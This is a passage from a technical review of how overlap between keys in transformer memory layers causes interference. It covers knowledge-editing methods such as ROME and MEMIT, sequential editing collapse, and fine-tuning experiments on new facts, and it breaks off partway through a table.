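However, packing facts more tightly makes them harder to learn. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer that must pick one informative token from a sequence and recall its label. A smaller dimension stores more facts per parameter but requires more training examples. The transformer can be close to optimal in both storage and the number of training examples when sequences are short, but not when they are long.

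An MLP layer can store more facts than a single matrix because its width adds capacity. Nichani and colleagues construct one whose capacity is roughly proportional to its number of parameters. Its nonlinearity raises the overlap between two inputs to a power before the overlap affects the output. If the power is three, a random overlap of 0.025 shrinks to about 0.00002, but an overlap of 0.7 shrinks only to 0.34. The layer therefore almost eliminates the crosstalk that comes from a lack of room but keeps much of the crosstalk between close inputs. Trained layers may work differently, since the construction uses random weights in the first matrix.

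### Shared meaning

Palit and colleagues represent the effect of meaning with a simple formula. Each key is a mixture of a part that all the facts share and a part of its own:

k = √α μ + √(1−α) e

Here μ is a unit vector shared by all facts, e is a random unit vector specific to each fact, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The square roots keep the key's length close to one.

Multiplying out the inner product of two such keys gives

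kᵢ·kⱼ = α + √(α(1−α)) (μ·eᵢ + μ·eⱼ) + (1−α) eᵢ·eⱼ

Every inner product on the right involves at least one random vector and averages zero, so the expected overlap is α. The random terms together have a variance of (1−α²)/d. With d = 1,600 and α = 0.5, the overlap is therefore nearly always between 0.43 and 0.57. When α is zero, the keys are random and their typical overlap is 1/√d.

Network size affects the two causes very differently. The forgetting law uses S, the sum of the squared overlaps between an old fact's key and the keys of all the new facts. For M new facts, the expected value of S is M(α² + (1−α²)/d). The table gives S for 10,000 new facts.

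| Shared part α | S with d = 1,600 | S with d = 6,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 106 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 2,505 | 2,501 |

Quadrupling the dimension cuts S to a quarter when the keys are random, but barely changes S once the keys share even a tenth of their squared length. A wider network still reduces interference, because the law divides S by d, but it does not separate Milan's key from Turin's. The overlaps that come from this shared part are also nearly all positive, so any error the new facts have in common moves all the old facts in the same direction.

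Real subjects have many features, and each pair of subjects shares only some of them. The formula extends to this case if each feature f has its own vector μ_f and weight α_f, and the specific part has the remaining weight. If the feature vectors are orthogonal, the expected overlap between two keys is the sum of the weights of the features their subjects share.

Suppose the feature "is a city" has a weight of 0.3, "is a footballer" 0.3 and "is Italian" 0.2. Milan's key then overlaps Turin's by 0.5, since both are Italian cities, and Athens's by 0.3, since both are cities. It overlaps the key of the Italian footballer Roberto Baggio by 0.2 and doesn't overlap that of the Brazilian footballer Pelé, though Baggio's and Pelé's keys overlap by 0.3 because they share the footballer feature. Writing a new fact about Turin would disturb the facts stored about Milan, Athens and Baggio in proportion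 to how much their keys overlap Turin's, but not those about Pelé. These sums are only approximate for a real network, where the features are in superposition and some tend to occur together, such as "is Italian" and "is European".

Wording can also give keys a shared part. In the synthetic biographies that Palit and colleagues use, the key for a fact combines the person's name with an attribute, such as a hometown. Questions about hometowns all have much the same form, so their keys share a part even when the people are unrelated. An invented name can also pick up features from its spelling, as Kaplan and colleagues found when they tested invented place names with a probe for "is a city".

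This overlap doesn't have to reduce the number of facts that a memory can hold. A matrix can ignore the shared direction μ, losing only one dimension, and recall each fact from the part of its key that is specific to it. Giorlandino and colleagues make a similar point about random keys that are more spread out in some directions than in others. As long as the keys have some spread in every direction, the matrix can undo the stretching, so the capacity is the same as for evenly spread keys. Shared meaning, like overlap in general, is therefore mainly a problem when the model learns facts one after another.

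### Why a useful memory needs overlap

A model has to recognise a fact in wordings it has not seen. A new phrasing of a question produces a slightly different key, and a write to the original key affects the new one only to the extent that the two overlap. If they were orthogonal, learning the answer to one phrasing would not help the model answer the other.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured this by writing new facts into Llama 2 7B with ROME and then changing how they referred to the subject. They compared the new keys with the original after whitening, on a scale where the original key scores 1. Adding long unrelated text left the similarity between 0.2 and 0.9, and the edits still worked about 90% of the time. Rephrasing the subject, such as from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally reduced the similarity to less than 0.4, and the success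 rate fell to about 62%. Shuffling the subject's tokens also reduced the similarity, in some cases to the level of random keys, and only about 13% of the edits still worked.

Overlap also lets a model make sensible guesses about new subjects. If a memory has stored "people speak Italian here" for 20 Italian cities, and a new Italian town's key overlaps each of theirs by 0.5, the memory returns "Italian" for the town with a strength of 10, even though it never stored that fact. The guess is right for most Italian towns but wrong for exceptions, such as a German-speaking town in South Tyrol. The same inner product causes the interference with Milan, so whether overlap helps or hurts depends only on whether the subjects' true answers match.

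In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) tried removing the overlap between 500 vectors from a system that searches for texts by meaning. They used the Gram-Schmidt procedure to make the vectors orthogonal one by one. The average overlap fell below 0.0001, and the accuracy of finding the nearest neighbour fell to zero. This loss of accuracy follows almost by definition, since orthogonal vectors are all equally far apart. The system's space has 1,024 dimensions, enough for 500 orthogonal vectors, so the original overlap came from the meaning of the texts and not from a lack of room.

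### How much do keys overlap in trained models?

Overlap between keys is widespread in raw activations. Hu and colleagues measured the angles between the keys of different facts in the last layer of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and found no tendency towards right angles. Kaplan and colleagues compared last-layer hidden states and found that even random identifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with real cities.

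Barman and colleagues calculated the "participation ratio" of the hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B, which provides another estimate of overlap. This ratio is the number of directions that would give the same concentration of variance if the hidden states varied equally along each of them. The hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, but their participation ratio was only 17.9. If vectors have similar lengths after their average is subtracted, their mean squared overlap is one divided by the participation ratio. The typical overlap is the square root of this, 0.24, which is about 14 times the 0.017 expected for random vectors with 3,584 dimensions.

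After whitening, however, most pairs of facts barely interfere, while a few interfere strongly. Hu and colleagues calculated p, the whitened overlap that determines how far a ROME edit moves another fact, for every pair among 128 facts that all the models in the study could complete correctly. They took the facts from CounterFact, a dataset for testing model editing, and read each key at the last token of the subject, in every layer of 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. In all 11 models, the values of p formed a sharp peak at zero with a long tail.

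Hu and colleagues interpret the peak as a sign that models try to store facts orthogonally and fall short because of limited capacity. But whitening produces small overlaps whatever a model has learned. Let C be the average of k_j k_jᵀ over the stored keys. Averaging the square of p over those keys gives

mean of p(k, k_j)² = kᵀC⁻¹C C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)² = 1 / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

and kᵀC⁻¹k itself averages D, the number of entries in a key. A typical value of p is therefore about 1/√D, just as for random vectors. The guarantee applies to the Wikipedia tokens from which Hu and colleagues estimated C, and the subjects of 128 facts could behave differently. Even so, the peak at zero is weak evidence about how models organise their knowledge. The tail is more informative, because whitening fixes the average of p² but not how unevenly it is spread over the pairs.

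The same calculation explains part of the trend with size. Larger models had a narrower peak and fewer pairs in between. Keys have 3,072 entries in GPT-2 Small and 16,384 in GPT-J, so 1/√D falls from 0.018 to 0.008 regardless of what the models store. Hu and colleagues summarise the trend with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie very far from the rest. They take higher kurtosis to mean weaker superposition, but kurtosis does not measure the size of the overlaps, since multiplying every value of p by ten would leave it unchanged.

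Hu and colleagues list the 20 highest of the 16,256 values of p in the first layer of each of four models. The twentieth is 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. The poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky are near the top of every list. Hu and colleagues say that p for this pair is above 0.95, but their tables show it between 0.87 and 0.98 in the GPT-2 models, depending on which man's fact is written, and at 1.00 in GPT-J. An edit to this layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French.

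Mayakovsky and Bukovsky are both native speakers of Russian, and Hu and colleagues conclude that pairs of facts with a high p are closely related. Spelling is a simpler explanation for many of the pairs. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky end in the same letters, as do the French names Rambaud and Trabaud. In GPT-J, p is 1.00 between Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1, and in GPT-2 Large it is 0.41 between the Honda S2000 and Windows 2000. Some other pairs have the same subject in both facts, such as two sentences that place the University of Washington in Seattle.

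GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel in each layer, so its first MLP layer receives only the current token, without any context. Two subjects that end in the same token therefore have identical keys there. This would account for the seven pairs at exactly 1.00 and the sudden drop to 0.13 after them. The clearest result in the comparison thus comes from keys that contain almost no information about the subject. ROME edits a layer in the middle of the network, where keys can also reflect the subject's other tokens. Hu and colleagues report overlapping pairs there too, and more widespread overlap in later layers, but they list pairs only for the first layer.

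Yan and colleagues looked for close keys that similar spelling could not explain. They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for places where Llama 2 7B produced a whitened key similar to that of a CounterFact subject, excluding passages about the same subject. The closest match for Michael Jordan was the word "Kobe", evidently referring to the basketball player Kobe Bryant, in a sentence about career assists. The closest match for the BMW Z3 was a Toyota Celica, and for the American football player Emmitt Smith it was a list of baseball pitchers.

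These pairs share meaning but not letters, so whitening leaves some of the overlap that comes from shared features. It removes what stored keys generally have in common, such as being a name or a noun. A combination as rare as "star of American basketball" contributes little to C, so whitening hardly reduces it. The matches are the best out of 80 million tokens, so they show that such neighbours exist but not how common they are. Yan and colleagues also report raw similarity scores, such as 3,899 for Jordan and Kobe. These can't be converted into values of p because they aren't divided by the squared length of the written key.

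Most pairs of keys therefore overlap in raw activations, but after whitening the overlap is concentrated in a minority of pairs. How much a plain gradient step changes another fact depends on the raw overlap, while the effect of a ROME edit depends on p. Fine-tuning should thus disturb many facts a little and close neighbours more, while a ROME edit should leave most facts alone and badly damage a few.

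### Does a memory organised by meaning have to forget?

Barman and colleagues argue that it does. Their "no-escape theorem" covers what they call kernel-threshold memories, and it rests on five axioms:

- **A1:** the memory scores each stored item by the inner product of the item's vector with a query vector, or by an increasing function of it.
- **A2:** only the part of a vector that represents meaning helps the memory find the right item.
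- **A3:** the vectors are the best possible ones for retrieval under a limited budget of information.
- **A4:** close to any item, the number of other items within a distance r grows like a fixed power of r, as it does in a space with a finite number of dimensions.
- **A5:** some items that the memory never stored lie very close to a weighted average of items that it did store.

From the first three axioms, Barman and colleagues derive that meaning occupies a limited number of directions, however long the vectors are. A1 and A4 imply that every item has a neighbourhood into which new items will sometimes fall. If μ is the chance that a new item lands there and Λ is the expected number of new items so far, the probability of still retrieving the original item is

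R = exp(−μΛ)

With μ = 0.001, the probability is 37% after 1,000 new items and less than 0.01% after 10,000. It approaches zero as the number of new items grows. The last axiom leads to false recall, because a memory that accepts all the stored items by a wide enough margin must also accept the item between them, whatever the threshold.

R is the probability that no new item has landed in the neighbourhood. The theorem derives the probability that a competitor arrives, but it assumes that a single competitor is enough to lose the original item. That assumption is reasonable for a search system that returns only the closest match, but in an MLP layer, a fact with a wide enough margin survives a close neighbour.

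A1 does not fit an MLP layer either. In a vector database, each item has its own entry, and its score depends on that entry alone. In an associative memory, every stored fact contributes to an answer's score, and a suitable matrix can cancel the crosstalk between close neighbours, as in the worked example with Milan and Bergadena. Barman and colleagues say their theorem covers searches for similar hidden states, but looking up a fact in a weight matrix is a different operation. As for A3, nobody has shown that training gives a language model the best possible keys under any such budget.

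For MLP layers, the theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that as a model learns more facts about similar subjects, more of their keys will be close together. Whether the model then forgets depends on the margins and on how training writes the new facts, and the theorem includes neither.

Barman and colleagues also tested a language model's own knowledge by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the 14,267 questions in PopQA, a dataset of simple factual questions. They grouped the questions by their number of near neighbours. The model correctly answered every question with fewer than 50 neighbours, but its accuracy was 25.7% with 50 to 200, 17.0% with 200 to 500 and 11.3% with more than 1,000. Barman and colleagues describe this as interference in the model's weights.

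However, their neighbours come from a separate model, BGE-large, and not from any measure of similarity between Qwen's own keys. BGE-large turned the questions and 20,000 Wikipedia sentences into vectors, and any sentence with a cosine similarity above 0.4 counted as a neighbour. The sentences also stand in for Qwen's training data, which is vastly larger.

The perfect score in the first group is also suspicious. Barman and colleagues do not report how many questions each group contained, but the first probably had very few, since accuracy drops from 100% there to 25.7% in the next. Without the first group, accuracy still falls, but only from 25.7% to 11.3%.

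Other differences between the groups could produce that decline. Language models know much more about popular subjects than obscure ones, a pattern PopQA was created to study, and Barman and colleagues do not control for popularity. An obscure name may add so little information to BGE-large's embedding of a question that the question ends up near many general sentences on its topic. The type of question could matter too. For example, questions about film producers might be both harder and closer to more Wikipedia sentences than questions about capitals.

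The test also measures only what the model knows at the end of training, so a fact the model never learned looks the same as one it learned and lost. The correlation is compatible with interference between neighbouring keys, but establishing the cause would require adding neighbours to a model's training data while keeping everything else the same.

All five authors work at a company called Sentra and declare financial interests in another company, Dynamis Labs, which hosts the study's code. They conclude that better memory needs new architectures and ways of managing interference, not just larger models. Readers can check the theorem from its axioms, but the PopQA result depends on the embedding model, threshold and groups chosen. That result needs an independent replication that reports the group sizes and controls for popularity.

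## What happens to nearby facts when a single fact is edited?

Editing gives a cleaner test of the interference formula than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains on many facts at once and changes the keys as well as the values. A ROME edit writes one value under one known key without changing the other keys at that layer. If the formula describes real models, an edit should damage facts whose whitened overlap p with the edited key is high and leave the rest intact.

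### The neighbourhood test

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset partly to look for this kind of damage. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to write into a model, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", and a set of neighbourhood prompts, which repeat the question for other subjects with the same true answer. One such subject is Robert Millikan, also a physicist, and the edit should not change the model's answer about him. The neighbourhood score is the percentage of these prompts for which the edited model gives the true answer ("physics") a higher probability than the false one ("medicine").

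Meng and colleagues compared ROME with two forms of fine-tuning, each applied to a single layer. Plain fine-tuning trains on the new statement until the model has learned it, and constrained fine-tuning also limits how much each weight can change. The table's "reworded" columns give the percentage of rephrasings of the edited statement for which the model preferred the new answer.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, reworded | GPT-2 XL, neighbours | GPT-J, reworded | GPT-J, neighbours |
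|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.7 | 78.1 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.9 | 40.4 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 48.7 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 75.4 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

In these 2022 results, GPT-J got only about one in ten neighbouring facts right after plain fine-tuning on one false statement. ROME lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 2.7 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J. Constrained fine-tuning caused a similarly small drop in GPT-J, but fewer than half of its edits still worked when the prompt was reworded.

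The "no edit" row matters because the unedited models already failed about a fifth of the neighbourhood prompts. Park and Jo (2026) similarly warn in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that a low result on a stricter score, which requires the model to generate the neighbour's original answer, may only mean that the model never knew the neighbours' facts.

Meng and colleagues also used a question-answering dataset called zsRE to test facts with no special connection to the edit. Plain fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on these facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%, and ROME did not lower it at all. This suggests that the damage concentrates on related facts, but only the neighbourhood score compares the true answer with the newly written one. A general bias towards "medicine" would therefore lower that score and barely change accuracy on zsRE.

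CounterFact's neighbours also share a question and an answer, but that doesn't mean they share a key. Fine-tuning a layer adds an outer product for every token in the statement, including the closing words "area of work is". Those words produce similar keys in a question about Millikan, so the damage to the fact about him may come more from the shared wording than from any resemblance between him and Curie. ROME writes only under the key at the last token of Curie's name, which may be why it avoids most of this damage.

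*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo and Guo, 2026) measured the overlap directly in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo had already found that edits to such models work best in the same place as in GPT, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Guo and Guo's "trigger strength" has the same formula as p. In the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA, it averaged about 0.6 for rewordings of an edited statement and 0.03 for CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. The edit therefore moved a typical neighbour about 3% as far as the edited fact, and a fact with an ordinary margin should survive a shift that small.

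However, p alone does not predict the neighbourhood score. Guo and Guo built some edits from a single form of the statement and others from several partly masked forms. The neighbours' average trigger strength was 0.03 for both, but LLaDA's neighbourhood score was 57 with the single form and 74 with the masked forms. Interference also depends on the size of the error, which may have differed between the two sets of edits. A few neighbours could also have had a p much higher than the average. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the size of each write and each neighbour's p.

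### Two facts about the same subject

Edits about a single subject are the other extreme, where the keys are almost identical. In a left-to-right model, the representation of "James" cannot include the words that come after it, so "James plays for" and "James is a citizen of" have the same key at that token. Editing James's citizenship therefore shifts the output for his team by the full amount (p = 1).

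Editing James's citizenship need not destroy an earlier edit about his team. MEMIT finds each new value by adding a correction to the layer's current output, so the vector still contains the team when the citizenship is added. A trained model's output for "James" already carries many attributes. The model loses the team only if the citizenship correction happens to leave another team's score above the correct team's.

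Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) found in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* that this kind of loss is common. CounterFact averages only 1.1 records per subject, so they built a dataset of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. They then ran sequences of edits in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, in which the first and last edits concerned either the same subject or different ones, and repeated each setup 30 times with different facts. With ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, the first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject.

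To check the cause, Duan and colleagues used MEMIT to write two facts into GPT-J. When both facts were about the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the earlier edit succeeded significantly less often than when the subjects differed. In a separate test, they made more edits per subject while keeping the total number fixed. The edits became less successful, but the neighbourhood score stayed the same. The formula predicts this, because a conflict over James's key should mostly affect facts about James.

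Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, found the same conflict when MEMIT writes many facts in one batch. They attached the same 100 relations and answers either to a single subject, John Smith, or to 100 different people. MEMIT's success rate hardly changed as the batch grew when the facts were about different people, but with John Smith alone it dropped sharply as soon as the batch contained two facts and was below 50% at ten.

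MEMIT's update formula accounts for the drop. Suppose n facts share the key k, and fact i needs the correction δᵢ. Leaving aside that MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers, the update moves the output for k by

(δ₁ + … + δₙ) · s / (1 + ns), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k

When ns is much larger than one, this is the average of the corrections. Each fact gets 1/n of its own correction, plus 1/n of every correction meant for the others. Facts with different keys can usually avoid this averaging, even if the keys overlap.

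Dong and colleagues' fix, MEMIT-Merge, searches for one value that gives the right answers to all the questions about a subject. The table shows the percentage of successful edits in batches of 100. "Fine-tuning" again refers to constrained fine-tuning.

| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject | Fine-tuning, different subjects | Fine-tuning, one subject |
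|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 | 23 | 26 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 | 47 | 52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 38 | 71 | 73 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99 | 31 | 67 | 23 | 28 |

When edits share a key, MEMIT-Merge succeeds about twice as often as MEMIT, so much of MEMIT's failure comes from calculating the corrections separately. Edits that share a key can conflict, and the severity depends on their values.

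Fine-tuning did about as well when the edits shared one subject as when they covered many. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the conflict is specific to MEMIT and its relatives. Fine-tuning can use the keys of the relation words to tell John Smith's doctoral advisor from his father, so it can avoid the conflict. But its success rate in the two Qwen models was so low that sharing a subject could hardly have lowered it further.

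Dong and colleagues also varied how close the keys were. In "John Smith's doctoral advisor is", nothing comes before the name, so every fact about him has the same key. In "The name of the doctoral advisor of John Smith is", the relation comes first and affects the key. This wording raised the average Euclidean distance between keys from 0 to 10.5, compared with about 26 for different people. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, edits succeeded more often as the distance grew. This is the closest these experiments come to a dose-response curve. However, some comparisons changed the wording as well as the distance, and an unwhitened distance can't be converted into p.

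Another way to test the idea is to edit facts in a diffusion model. Guo and Guo found that LLaDA's first attention layer copies the wording of the relation into the subject's representation, even when the relation comes after the subject. Two facts about James should therefore have different keys in LLaDA, and editing one should disturb the other less than in GPT-J.

### Editing one link in a ring

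While the experiments on shared subjects vary the overlap between keys, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, varied the change the edit has to make. They trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities, arranged in three rings, each with its own random order. Each fact states which entity lies one to four steps clockwise or anticlockwise from another in one of the rings. The model learned between 94% and 99% of the facts in each ring, and its internal representations of the entities also formed a ring.

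Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to replace a single correct answer with an entity one to four steps away from it. A one-step change lowered accuracy in a ring they had not edited by 1.9 points, a two-step change lowered it by 66.7 points, and changes of three or four steps lowered it by about 75 points.

To measure the damage to the ring itself, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit. Their distortion score, which is zero when nothing moves, was about 1.8 for a one-step edit, 21 for two steps and 27 for four. They call this distortion representation shattering. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes caused it, and they lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Among those corrections, the ones that caused more distortion also tended to lower accuracy more (r² = 0.905).

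"Distance" here means how far the new answer is from the old one, not how far a damaged fact is from the edited one, so the experiment varies the error in the interference formula but not p. The damage also doesn't look local. Three-step edits caused drops of between 75 and 77 points in all three rings, including the two that the edit should have left unchanged.

The formula alone does not explain why distortion rose more than tenfold when the distance doubled from one step to two. ROME may need a much larger write to reach an answer two steps away, or the rest of the network may amplify the disturbance. A larger write could also cause both the distortion and the loss of accuracy, without one causing the other. Nishi and colleagues consider the causal link compelling but do not claim to have formally proved it.

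A single edit did far more damage here than in GPT-2 XL, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to language models. Nishi and colleagues found a milder version in Llama 3 8B. They used MEMIT to write 36 false statements about the calendar, such as "eight months after January is August." Each set of edits shifted the answers by one, two or three months. Larger shifts distorted the model's ring of months more and lowered its score further on MMLU-Redux, a general reasoning benchmark. The lower score is better evidence of damage elsewhere than the distorted ring, since the edits were about the months themselves.

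How broad the subject is may also matter. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, edited 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, using facts arranged in hierarchies from broad concepts down to specific examples. Edits sometimes changed related facts that should have stayed the same, especially when the edited concept was broad. This may be because the key for a broad concept overlaps the keys of many narrower ones, but testing this directly would require measuring those keys.

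### Thousands of edits

Most single edits in language models do little harm, but their small effects accumulate. When Hu and colleagues edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME, the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell gradually until it forgot them. They attribute this to overlap between the facts' keys, but their experiment did not test whether the model forgot the facts with the highest p first.

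According to the formula, interference can cause little loss after 100 edits and severe loss after thousands, provided the edits mostly push in different directions. With the p of 0.03 that Guo and Guo measured for neighbours, and errors of equal size in random directions, a neighbour moves by about 0.3 times the size of one error after 100 edits and 3 times that size after 10,000. If the errors all point the same way, it moves by 3 times the size of one error after only 100 edits.

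Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. They used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B, in 20 rounds of 100. Both the edits and the model's scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, stayed stable in the early rounds, but they got worse quickly after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20.

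Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple input-output channels:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each channel picks out the part of the input along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. The input directions vᵢ are all at right angles to each other, as are the output directions uᵢ. Zhang and colleagues argue that the dominant directions, those with the largest singular values, support the model's general abilities and that repeated edits gradually corrupt these directions.

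With only its strongest channels, which made up 5% of the sum of all singular values, the model retained about 63% of its GLUE performance. Random noise of a fixed size did far more harm in the dominant directions than in the weak ones. Over the 20 rounds of editing, the dominant directions turned until they were nearly at right angles to their starting positions.

The timing fits less well. Performance fell rapidly after round 10, but the overall similarity between the old and new dominant channels dropped sharply only after about round 15, so that drop cannot have started the collapse. The more gradual turning of individual directions might have started it, but the order of events doesn't show that it did.

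Zhang and colleagues also tried REVIVE, which removes any part of an update that involves a dominant input or output direction. Llama 3's GLUE performance fell to near zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT alone. With REVIVE, edited models kept an average of 86% of their original GLUE performance after 10,000 edits.

The overlap and spectral explanations are partly compatible. The change in a fact's output is always the update multiplied by that fact's key, whatever happens to the singular vectors. If most keys share a component along W's dominant input directions, a change there will disturb most facts. The overlap explanation would then also predict that noise in those directions does the most harm. One could test whether the two explanations describe the same damage by comparing W's dominant input directions with the directions that keys share most.

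The neighbourhood scores suggest that REVIVE, which protects the dominant directions, only partly protects nearby facts. Unedited Llama 3 scored 89.7, and after 10,000 edits with MEMIT it scored 48.1, about what guessing between two answers would give. REVIVE raised this only to 62.2. In GPT-J, the corresponding scores were 83.5, 53.6 and 66.5. REVIVE saved most of the model's general ability but prevented less than half of the damage to neighbours. The simplest explanation is that overlap still damages related facts even when the dominant directions are protected.

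Better-learned edits may also do more harm to nearby facts. With an editor called NSE, Llama 3 had a neighbourhood score of 86.1 after 10,000 edits, but only 44% of the edits carried over to new wordings. Adding REVIVE raised that share to 92% and lowered the neighbourhood score to 65.7. Zhang and colleagues point out that a high neighbourhood score can mean that the edits failed.

REVIVE may help mainly because it makes the updates much smaller, regardless of which directions it protects. In one GPT-J layer, the overall size of the weights grew from 106 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits with MEMIT and to 20,947 after 10,000. With REVIVE, it reached only 163.

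Between 2,000 and 10,000 edits, the matrix became 3.7 times larger. Equal updates would have made it about 2.2 times larger if their directions were random and 5 times larger if they all pointed the same way, so either the updates partly line up or the later ones are bigger. Over all 10,000 edits, the sum of the absolute values of the entries grew only about sixfold, so most of the growth must be in a small fraction of the weights.

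*Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that handle both images and text. Early edits change different sets of weights, while later ones keep changing the same small set, mostly in the same direction. If MEMIT's edits do the same in text-only models, their interference will grow faster than the random-direction estimate suggests.

To compare the two explanations directly, researchers could follow individual facts through a long series of edits. For each fact, they could sum p times the error over all the edits and separately measure how much of the fact's key lies along the dominant directions. If the summed interference better predicts which facts the model loses first, that would favour the overlap explanation. If facts with very different sums fail together once the dominant directions have turned, that would favour the spectral one. In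 a separate run, researchers could shrink MEMIT's updates to the size of REVIVE's without changing their direction. If that also prevented the collapse, the size of the updates would matter more than the directions they damage.

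## Does fine-tuning damage most the facts whose keys lie closest?

Developers usually change a model by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples, not by editing single facts. If the forgetting law is right, the new facts whose keys lie closest to the old ones should do the most damage.

Researchers had suspected that new facts in fine-tuning data make a model more likely to invent answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples. A question counted as unknown if the model never got it right, and as highly known if its most likely answer was right with every set. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown ones, and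 tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when its score on a development set peaked, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the more of them there were, the worse it did on the test. A linear formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

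accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

Here K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set.

When the model was trained on unknown facts alone, its accuracy fell even on highly known test questions, from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end. When it was trained on highly known facts alone, its accuracy on those questions stayed above 98%. Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy by up to 6 points on seven types of question that were not in the training data, compared with up to 14 points on the types that were. Gekhman and colleagues took the harm to these other types as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that its knowledge does not support.

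Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models and interpreted the loss as forgetting. They asked each question 20 times, each time with three random worked examples, and kept only the facts that a model always got right or always got wrong. They used four types of fact: a place's country, a country's capital, and a creative work's language and country of origin. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested on highly known facts that were not in the training data.

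Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned the question format in the first two epochs (passes through the data), and its accuracy on held-out facts rose to 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on known facts only, accuracy ended at 96%. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, losing 11 to 12 points. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, held-out accuracy also fell, from a peak of 86.9% to 79.5%, although that test had only 229 questions.

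Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less securely. In the 1.5B model, accuracy fell from 64% to 43% on questions it had answered correctly with some sets of examples but not others. Training on known facts alone left it at about 60%, so the unknown facts account for about 17 of the 21 points lost. The law predicts this if less secure facts have smaller margins, which seems likely, but Kaplan and colleagues did not measure the margins.

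Training only on facts the model already knows can also lower its accuracy on other facts. Some facts were never the model's most likely answer, but it sometimes produced them when sampling at random. Accuracy on these started at about 15%, fell to 4% or 5% after training on known facts alone, and stayed near 14% when the data included unknown facts. Interference from new facts cannot explain this loss, because it was larger when the data contained no new facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts makes hard ones less accessible.

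In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), accuracy on old individuals collapsed within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new individuals, before the model had learned much about them. This timing is compatible with interference, because the error driving each step is largest before the model has learned the new fact.

### Invented towns and random identifiers

The 8,000 unknown facts had many kinds of subjects, so the results could not show whether similarity mattered. Kaplan and colleagues therefore invented facts that all answered one question, "Which country is X located in?" For one set, they made names such as Bergadena by cutting the names of real places into tokens and recombining them, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. For the other, they used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They assigned each name a real country at random and trained on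 between 1,000 and 1,000,000 facts from one set.

The model learned all the new facts in both cases and still got at least 90% of the known training facts right. But a million place-like names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points from its peak, while identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale.

Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each place-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between each kind of name and real cities, using the last layer's hidden state at the name's final token. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier on hidden states, to distinguish cities from other things. The last column shows the loss on held-out facts, in percentage points, after training on 10,000 new facts.

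| New names | Cosine with real cities | Probe's probability of "city" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
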